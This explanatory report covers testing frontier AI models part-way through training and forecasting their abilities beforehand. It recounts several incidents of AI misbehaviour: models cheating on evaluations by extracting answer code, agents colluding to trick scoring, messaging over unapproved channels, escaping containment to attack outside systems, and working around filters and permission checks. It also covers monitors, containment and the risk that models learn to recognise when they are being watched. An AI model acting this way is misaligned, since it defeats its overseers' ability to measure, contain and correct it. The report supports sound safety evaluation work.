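# Testing AI Models During Training and Forecasting Their Capabilities Before Training

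## How a frontier model is built, and when it is usually tested

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. A developer builds a frontier model through a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, first until the model predicts text well and later until it follows instructions and carries out tasks. Developers do not program these abilities by hand. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that researchers cannot easily tell in advance which tasks a language model will manage. They therefore have to test it.

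Governments and independent evaluators usually test a model in the last days or weeks before release, when its training is nearly over and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Two ways to learn about a model sooner are to test it partway through training and to forecast its abilities before training starts. How much either method can reveal depends on what exists at each stage of the model's development and who has access to it.

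### One model's life, in order

A developer begins by setting a budget for compute, the amount of calculation that training will take. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because mistakes at that scale are expensive, the developer first trains a series of much smaller models to compare datasets and settings. At this stage, only plans, data and these small models exist, and outsiders ordinarily see none of them.

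Pretraining comes next and usually takes longest. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training computation then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable next time. Loss measures how poorly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one in four, the loss is 1.39; if it was one in two, the loss is 0.69. Developers average the loss over text kept out of training and watch the average fall throughout the run. This average is precise, but it does not directly show whether the model can do a particular task, such as writing a working computer virus.

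The developer periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, partly so that a run that crashes can restart from the last copy. Each checkpoint is also a complete model that can be run, tested, trained further or stolen. Checkpoints from pretraining are awkward to test because they continue text rather than answer questions. Given an exam question, such a model may well write more exam questions instead of an answer. During pretraining, normally only the developer's staff have access to checkpoints.

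Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good grade. A growing share of progress comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. By this stage, several versions of the model exist at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outsiders also first get to test the model at this stage. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes giving selected evaluators early checkpoints, some with safety measures and some without.

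The developer then uses the model internally, often to help write the company's own code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal use as a separate stage between research and release. The main protection shifts from containment in sealed-off computing environments during research to behaviour testing and close monitoring during internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass a behaviour test before any internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

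Developers also learn about a model by using it internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that it paused access. Outsiders learn of such findings only if the developer discloses them.

At release, the public gets the model with safeguards, including training to refuse harmful requests and separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The same model can be released with different safeguards. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable blocks certain biology and cybersecurity work that Mythos permits for vetted users.

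Developers keep making changes after a model launches. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and later that month updated some of its alignment tests, corrected a set of medical benchmark scores and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. New tools or a new agent framework can let people get more out of a model even if its weights have not changed. The UK government's AI Security Institute would therefore like to test again when such tools or frameworks appear, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published before taking its present name in February 2025.

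### What a test can measure

The basic tool for testing a model is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The old and famous MMLU benchmark has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and philosophy. TIME reported scores of 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 92.3% for its successor o1, both 2024 models, and noted that 100% is often impossible because some of the answer keys are wrong.

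Most benchmarks measure useful skills, but safety testers care more about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its own scale for cybersecurity because the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks that exploit them without human direction, even against many well-defended targets. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one.

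Part of the uncertainty comes from elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the tester failed to elicit it. A model that fails a hacking exercise in a plain chat window may pass once it can run commands and read the error messages. The AI Security Institute uses better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, added software tools and attempts to get past refusals, but it said it was still far from knowing whether it had found the most a model could do. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the tester tunes the prompts on the test tasks themselves, so the institute keeps separate tasks for practice and testing.

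All of this concerns what a model *can* do. To test safeguards, the tester instead plays the attacker and tries to get harmful help from a system that is supposed to refuse. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, the attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that is highly capable in biology may still do well on safeguard tests.

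Alignment tests, which examine a model's behaviour or aims, look for harm that no user requested. They check whether the model lies about its work, exceeds its permissions or hides what it is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the in-house outputs it monitored. The model seems to have done this to finish the user's task rather than for a purpose of its own. That is mildly reassuring, but a very capable model could also get a perfect record on such tests because it had learned to tell when someone was watching.

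In practice, a model's behaviour can interfere with tests of its capability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers none of its figures a robust measurement.

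In principle, a tester can look for a capability in a checkpoint long before training ends. But many safeguards are added only in post-training or are separate from the model, so there is little of them to test before then.

### Who tests, and for how long

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, says it ran most of its evaluations in-house. A small group of independent evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also tests models, as do government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026, CAISI announced plans to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

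The arrangements are largely voluntary, and developers set many of the terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Developers can also stop giving access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, even though the company had earlier given government researchers systems from several stages of development.

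The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the company or by vendors it chooses. Of the fifteen model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR did three with no company involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But an evaluator can do that only after a model is released.

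Many developers never disclose how long outside evaluators get to test a model. When developers or evaluators do disclose it, the periods are mostly short. The figures below come from system cards and evaluators' reports collected in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model and release | Tester | Access or working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
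| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The AI Security Institute sorts its testing into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Tests with hand-made elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks. The deepest tier, which includes full expert attacks on the model and sometimes studies of how much it helps real people, can take several weeks. Three working days are therefore enough for automated tests and little else. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which also had early access to Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because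 the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Evaluators who get a week of access can't always test for the whole week. In July 2026, evaluators told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They may also receive an earlier checkpoint than the one the public gets, as METR did for GPT-4.5.

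After release, the emphasis moves to monitoring. OpenAI runs automated checks for misbehaviour on all of Astra's work with tools, both for outside customers and for OpenAI's own staff. The company's risk assessments also draw on post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents, among other sources. The UK institute tests released models too, partly to have a baseline for the next model.

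### Two ways of knowing sooner

Some evaluators, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, now want outsiders to test models during training. The tester takes a checkpoint from the middle of the run, makes it usable enough to test, and measures what it can do so far, though the model is still changing. A forecaster needs no checkpoint and instead fits a trend to smaller or older models, then extends it to the model the developer plans to build. Forecasting gives more warning than testing a checkpoint, but its evidence is weaker and it is easier to get wrong.

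The decision to start a run depends on forecasts, supported by tests on the small trial models, because nothing else exists yet. Checkpoints are most useful later, when developers decide whether to continue the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A month earlier, the company had put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

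Decisions about how to secure a model need both testing during training and forecasting. Anyone who steals a checkpoint gets all its capabilities, so security measures have to be in place before the model becomes dangerous, and good security takes time to build. Preliminary evidence that Astra had Critical-level hacking ability emerged before its release, and OpenAI responded by encrypting the checkpoints and tightening access to them. A forecast might have allowed OpenAI to start this work earlier.

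*Internal use* requires a test of the exact checkpoint that the developer's staff will run, while *release* requires tests of the finished model with its safeguards on. Forecasts can still help with release testing, because evaluators can use them to decide months ahead which difficult experiments to have ready for their few days of access.

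## The case for testing before a model is finished

In January 2025, METR argued in a short essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that tests scheduled around a model's launch date come too late for some of the worst risks. The criticism applies to METR's own earlier work and to that of Apollo Research, the UK institute and the large developers.

### Why a release test can come too late

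METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, simply because a company possesses it or uses it in-house. It contrasts this with products that companies already test before sale. Car makers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger the people who buy or use them, so a car that fails its crash test and never leaves the factory hurts nobody. Testing before release would also suit AI models if most of the harm came from malicious customers or very wide use.

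Theft is the clearest example of a risk that testing shortly before release does little to reduce. The theft may happen before the test, and the test doesn't assess the security protecting the model. Anyone who copies a checkpoint can run it without the developer's filters, bans or monitoring. Thieves may also use stolen research secrets to build their own model.

Staff can misuse a model too, for ideological or more practical reasons, and they often have access to it weeks before anyone outside does. A test run after internal use has begun cannot prevent that misuse. METR also raises a political concern, that the public probably doesn't want a handful of people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems.

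The model itself may also cause harm. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, might pursue an aim that nobody gave it. METR's examples are sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights off the company's computers, and persuading or coercing people to help it. This could happen before release, or even during training, because reinforcement learning often has the model running code and using tools. This was the most speculative part of the argument in January 2025, but it is less speculative now.

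METR makes an important point about reversibility, though only in a footnote. If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can end customers' misuse by withdrawing it, and can end internal use in the same way. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights trained so far still exist. The developer could delete them, but that would discard a very expensive computation and do nothing about copies already stolen. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, however, nobody can undo the release, an exception METR does not discuss.

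METR concludes that developers should forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and should not build one that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous capabilities before staff use the model widely. METR's other recommendations include tighter security for weights, monitoring of internal use, published rules for deciding when to scale up, and protection for whistleblowers. It still supports testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but not enough. It bases this approach on the treatment of dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strict security long before anyone uses the results.

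### The plan of 2023

The idea of testing during training is older than METR's essay. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan that covers the whole life of a model. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

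Under this plan, the developer starts testing before the training run begins. It tests weaker models from earlier runs and from the experiments that lead up to the new one, then uses the results to forecast what the planned model will do. The developer uses this forecast in a written risk assessment. During the run, researchers repeat the tests for extreme risks at regular intervals. A sufficiently worrying result should lead the developer to delay a planned run or pause a current one. The developer can then study what went wrong, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

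Shevlane and colleagues also saw that a test at the end of development can miss things an earlier test would show. Development may finish with training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and scores from that stage are probably a poor measure of what the underlying model can do, which is what would matter to someone who stole the weights. The researchers wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that a developer could see an ability approaching a dangerous level before it got there.

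The 2023 paper mentions internal use in only one sentence, noting that even a coding assistant for the company's own AI researchers might need testing before use, for instance for the ability to insert subtle security flaws into code. METR later made this a central concern.

### What governments would gain

One reason for governments to want early results is to have time to prepare. If a new model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software, hospitals and power companies need to fix those flaws before attackers get a similar model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. This window can be very short. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI judged that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the company's highest level for hacking ability, and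 it released Astra 27 days later. Many organisations cannot replace old software that quickly, so a private warning to governments earlier in training would have been useful.

Early access would also let outsiders check the evidence while there is still time to act on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would assess training methods and processes as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank to work alongside its employees. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can discover that it cheats, but will have trouble finding out which part of training caused the cheating.

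Intelligence agencies study the people who might steal a model, and they know more than companies do about how foreign states go about it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) used a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In September 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Belfield expected companies to need help from their country's security agencies to reach the two highest levels. That help is most useful before the weights exist, so the agencies need to know about the training run in advance.

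Until recently, Belfield wrote, governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it, unless the company had chosen to tell them sooner. Belfield called it "untenable" to discover a model's abilities so late, by which time someone may already have stolen it. Governments may learn late even when a model affects their own systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

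### What happened in 2026

When METR wrote its essay, it had to argue mostly from what could happen. By the end of 2026, there were real cases to check the argument against. They support METR's view that unreleased models can do harm, but how much an earlier *test* would have helped varies from case to case.

A company can use a model internally for weeks before the public knows it exists. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a 2026 guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks. Six weeks is twice the longest period of access in the table of outside testing above. This doesn't show that any harm occurred, but a thief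 or a disloyal employee would have had those six weeks to steal or misuse the model, and a test timed to the announcement would have come after them. A test before internal use would have measured the model's hacking ability before that period began.

The clearest success for early testing is Astra, because preliminary evidence of its hacking ability emerged while part of its training was still under way. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it paused many research jobs until they met stricter security rules. It also slowed the model's release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests had confirmed the warning by September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during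 development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. For the level below, "High", the framework requires safeguards only for deployment.

The most serious incident came in July, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the outside inquiry, which the three investigators conducted at OpenAI over a total of six days. About 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on the test, and about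 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

A release test would probably never have caught this, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The strongest form of METR's argument is that models that are never released don't get a pre-release test, though the 2025 essay did not quite spell this out.

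But the July incident also happened during a test. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking ability, as good elicitation requires. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread could end with the model spreading. Running the same test a month earlier, in the same environment, might only have caused the break-in to happen a month earlier.

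Checking the agents' behaviour during training might have worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account under the same title, notes that agents had been exchanging messages through unapproved channels during training since May, at least five weeks before the attack. Someone who looked closely then could have seen this unintended coordination, but it is much less certain that they would have foreseen an attack on another company. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, before July, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

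On September 20, a research model still in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. These dates come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reported, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to start a new run with more alignment work rather than resume that model's training.

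Testing the model's abilities would have added little here, because OpenAI already knew after July that its models could get around barriers. It needed a better test of the barrier and the off switch. The company now has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. Both are arguably part of testing during training, though not the part people usually have in mind.

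Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that this was the second such halt in three months and that OpenAI said it expected to pause again. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs taught agents to misbehave, and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. Investigators would need checkpoints and records from before the incident to answer these questions.

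### Objections

An obvious objection is that risk jumps at release, when a model goes from a few thousand employees to many millions of users, some of whom want to do harm. If testers have only a few weeks, they should arguably use them just before release. Shevlane and colleagues themselves write that deployment greatly increases a model's exposure to the world, and therefore the possible risk. METR noted in its essay that the UK institute also concentrated on the stage before public release in 2024.

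The number of users jumps at release, but access to sensitive systems jumps earlier, when staff start using the model for real work. A model in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet, staff Slack messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI calls the start of internal use a major change in risk. Research can also involve larger operations than any customer would run. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The objection therefore holds only for some dangers. Helping a stranger make a biological weapon is mostly a risk of release, and tests of the safeguards against it can wait until the safeguards are built. Theft, sabotage and escape become risks as soon as the model is capable enough, so tests for the abilities they require should come early.

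Giving outsiders early access could also create risks. Each additional tester might leak details of the unfinished model or have their computer system broken into. Shevlane and colleagues worried that news of a strong result before launch would push competitors to rush their own models out and spend less time on safety.

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the model's test environment wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's website. Anthropic found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests. All three happened during evaluations by outside partners, again because of faulty network isolation, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报.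 Two of the affected companies noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them.

One remedy is to have testers work on the developer's premises. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its systems in a secure environment at its own site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and rules for publication. Testers also do not need the model's weights. OpenAI recorded that when outsiders examined o1 in 2024, they had snapshots from different stages of training but reached them through an interface or the company's API, a channel for sending requests to a model. Keeping outsiders away does not solve the problem of containment, since the environments that failed in July and September were OpenAI's own.

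During on-site work, however, the company controls what visitors see. By agreement, the inquiry into the July incident covered only the agents' behaviour, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the security breach, even though the investigators took no payment. To reduce the risk of leaks to competitors, Shevlane and colleagues suggest reporting only that a model has crossed a broad threshold and withholding the details until launch.

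Governments may not have enough people. Evaluators already struggle to test finished models, and they would have to examine several versions of each one, while officials would need the expertise to understand the results. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Belfield's reply was that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and in 2024 Belfield expected each to attempt one only once or twice a year. That reply is weaker now that Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 a little over ten weeks apart. One long pretraining run can yield several releases, but each round of post-training may add new abilities.

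Governments can require developers to run most of the tests, and have a small expert staff read the reports and check any that look doubtful. Maheshwari and colleagues offer a common format for reports that a developer would write whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model. A government that cannot evaluate a checkpoint can still benefit from knowing that it exists. But someone has to be able to tell a good report from a bad one, and OpenAI is among those asking governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models.

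The objection that matters most to developers and the current US government is that all this slows research. President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" in the week of OpenAI's September pause, arguing that America must keep its lead over China. Such measures have slowed work at OpenAI, which wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, in addition to putting its largest planned run on hold.

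Most of that cost, however, came from containment and monitoring that OpenAI had to add hurriedly after the July break-in, and little came from testing checkpoints. In early August, OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios. A company that builds the secure environment first should therefore lose less time later. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to keep other useful work ready for idle computers and not to promise customers or investors a launch date. Belfield thought that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a run costs, since companies already assess risks when they plan one, but gave no figure.

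Competition is a harder objection to answer, because a developer that pauses alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Amodei accepts some delay as the purpose of the exercise, and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But Amodei wants companies to agree on common limits, and concedes that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support.

Early results may also mislead, because an ability may appear only later in training or testers may fail to bring it out. Researchers found only many months after GPT-3 came out that it did much better on some problems if it reasoned step by step. Early tests can also be too short. After pausing internal use of its long-running model in 2026, OpenAI explained in July that a useful evaluation has to resemble real use in both the kind and the length of the work. A reassuring score halfway through training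 could do harm if it made managers less cautious.

A low score from an unfinished model is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the only sensible response is to test again. But a high score, if the tester has ruled out cheating, shows that the model can already do the task, and a thief could steal that checkpoint today, whatever happens later in training. OpenAI set a good example with Astra when it tightened its precautions based on early evidence, then ran more tests before giving the model a final rating.

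Frequent testing has a subtler danger that builds up over many rounds. If a developer tests a model for bad behaviour every few weeks and changes the training whenever the model fails, the developer may end up choosing training methods that produce models good at passing the tests, including models that only appear to behave well. Shevlane and colleagues raised this in 2023 and suggested keeping some tests private and unlike the training tasks. They also wanted developers to correct the underlying fault rather than the score. Tests of capability suffer less from this problem, because a developer that uses them only as a warning has no reason to train the model to do badly on them.

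## How models are tested part-way through training

Testing a model during its training takes six steps. The developer chooses a trigger in advance, saves a checkpoint when the run reaches it, makes the checkpoint usable, runs quick automated tests, follows up alarming results with slower tests, and decides whether to continue the run. Most of this uses ordinary tools. The hard parts are deciding how often to test and estimating how much better the finished model will be than the partly trained one.

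Such a test can change what a developer releases. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version at all. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version that it considered much improved. It published Apollo's finding in the model's system card.

### Choosing when to test

Compute is the obvious trigger for testing, because the developer always knows how much a run has used. The early safety frameworks used *effective* compute, which also accounts for better algorithms and data. For example, if a run uses three times the raw compute of the last model, and a new training method that reaches the same loss with half the computation, it has six times the effective compute of the last model.

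Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It also called for tests every three months to catch improvements in tools and in fine-tuning, which is brief extra training for a particular purpose. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published that December, OpenAI (2023) promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

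These multiples greatly affect when and how often a model is tested. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends with ten times the effective compute of the developer's last tested model. It passes twice that model's compute on day 20, four times on day 40, six times on day 60 and eight times on day 80. Ignoring the calendar clauses, OpenAI's rule would trigger three tests before the end (on days 20, 40 and 80), Anthropic's one (on day 40) and Google DeepMind's one (on day 60). Under Anthropic's rule, the run would continue for 60 days after its only test, reaching two and a half times its day-40 compute.

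After pretraining, compute is a poor guide to a model's ability, because reinforcement learning and better tools can add a lot of ability with comparatively little computation. This is presumably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind set testing intervals by time as well as by multiples of compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later kept the fourfold compute trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation.

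The UK's AI Security Institute suggested in 2024 that evaluators test a model when it overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training. This approach measures ability directly, so it can detect gains that come from new algorithms, but someone has to run the benchmarks often enough to notice them. It could also miss a narrow skill. The institute found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so an average score might barely change while one dangerous ability improves.

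A newer idea uses the loss itself. In 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits for frontier developers that would use perplexity, alongside other tests, as a sign that a model has reached a threshold, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2 and a loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of about 4. Developers already measure it throughout pretraining, and it needs no elicitation. But companies would have to agree on a common text to measure it on, and OpenAI did not specify the threshold.

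A developer can also test a model whenever it moves to a new stage, for example from research to staff use. The test then happens just before the model reaches more people or more sensitive systems. But a stage may last for months, and a developer that tests only when the stage changes would leave the model untested for all that time.

The 2026 frameworks are vaguer about timing than the originals. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, and the new version commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these reports and includes a section on outside review of them. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, has been able to request such a review since April. This is good for accountability, but a publishing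 schedule does not specify when in a training run the company will test.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and does not tie it to a multiple of compute. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model one risk at a time against the company's Critical Capability Levels.

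| Developer | Triggers in the first framework | Arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise in effective compute; every three months | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | More than twofold rise; major algorithmic breakthrough | Assessment possible throughout; reviews before staff use and release |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise; every three months of fine-tuning progress | Assessment against capability levels |

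The change has some merit, since the old multiples suited pretraining best and more of the progress now comes after pretraining. But it is still a loss, because an inspector with OpenAI's training logs could have checked whether the company tested at each doubling. The new wording says only what the company "may" do, which leaves an inspector no requirement to check.

### Making a checkpoint usable

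A raw checkpoint nearly always looks weaker than the model it will become. It has not learned to follow instructions, reason at length before answering or use software tools, so it scores zero on many agent tasks. Its loss is also slightly misleading, because developers usually make large adjustments to the parameters early in pretraining and small ones towards the end, and the loss drops noticeably in that last phase. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining therefore predicts text worse than a model whose training was planned to end after the same amount of compute.

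The easiest way to get answers from a pretraining checkpoint is to put several solved exam questions in front of the real one. The checkpoint continues text, so the natural continuation is then an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the tester can also measure the probability the model gives each option instead of having it write an answer. If it gives the right option 40% and the three wrong ones 20% each, a single sampled answer will probably be wrong, but the probabilities show that the model rates the right option most likely. Over a series of checkpoints, the right option's probability may rise slowly from 25%, the level of chance, well before the model can show the ability in a conversation.

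Brief fine-tuning brings a checkpoint closer to the finished model. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing base models with carefully tailored prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. However, a tester who fine-tunes a checkpoint on thousands of virology answers may be measuring knowledge that the fine-tuning added. To estimate the checkpoint's existing ability, the tester should teach it the form of the task and as little of the content as possible. But someone who stole the model could also teach it the content, so the higher score from training on content may be the relevant one for judging the danger of theft. Researchers have also used fine-tuning to predict abilities that appear suddenly in larger models.

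Outside evaluators often can't do any of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into "black-box" (sending questions and reading answers), "grey-box" (some view of the internals, such as output probabilities) and "white-box" (full access, including fine-tuning). External evaluators usually get black-box access. This is a handicap when testing a finished assistant and a greater one with a raw checkpoint, where they can do little besides put examples in the prompt. An evaluator invited to test a model during training should therefore probably ask for output probabilities and a fine-tuning service before asking for more time.

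When the checkpoint is too raw or too secret to share, testers can debug their tests and find out which prompts and tools work on a *proxy model*, an earlier model that resembles the new one. Testers can also use a finished proxy to estimate how much post-training adds. If the previous model scored 30 as a raw checkpoint and 44 when finished, and the new checkpoint scores 38, adding the same 14 points gives a first guess of 52 for the finished new model. That guess will be too low if post-training has improved since the previous model, as it usually has.

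Proxies are less reliable for behaviour than for ability. The research model mainly responsible for OpenAI's July break-in was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 日本時事新聞. In hindsight, Sol's cheating on METR's tests was a warning sign, but it would have been hard to predict an attack on another company from it.

### Quick tests first

Once testers have a usable checkpoint, they must decide how much testing to do. The AI Security Institute intended its three tiers of testing as a sequence in which the results of each tier can trigger the next. Testers start with automated tests. If these suggest a relevant improvement on the previous best model, testers add hand-made elicitation. If they then find a large jump in ability or a worrying result, they move on to full expert attacks.

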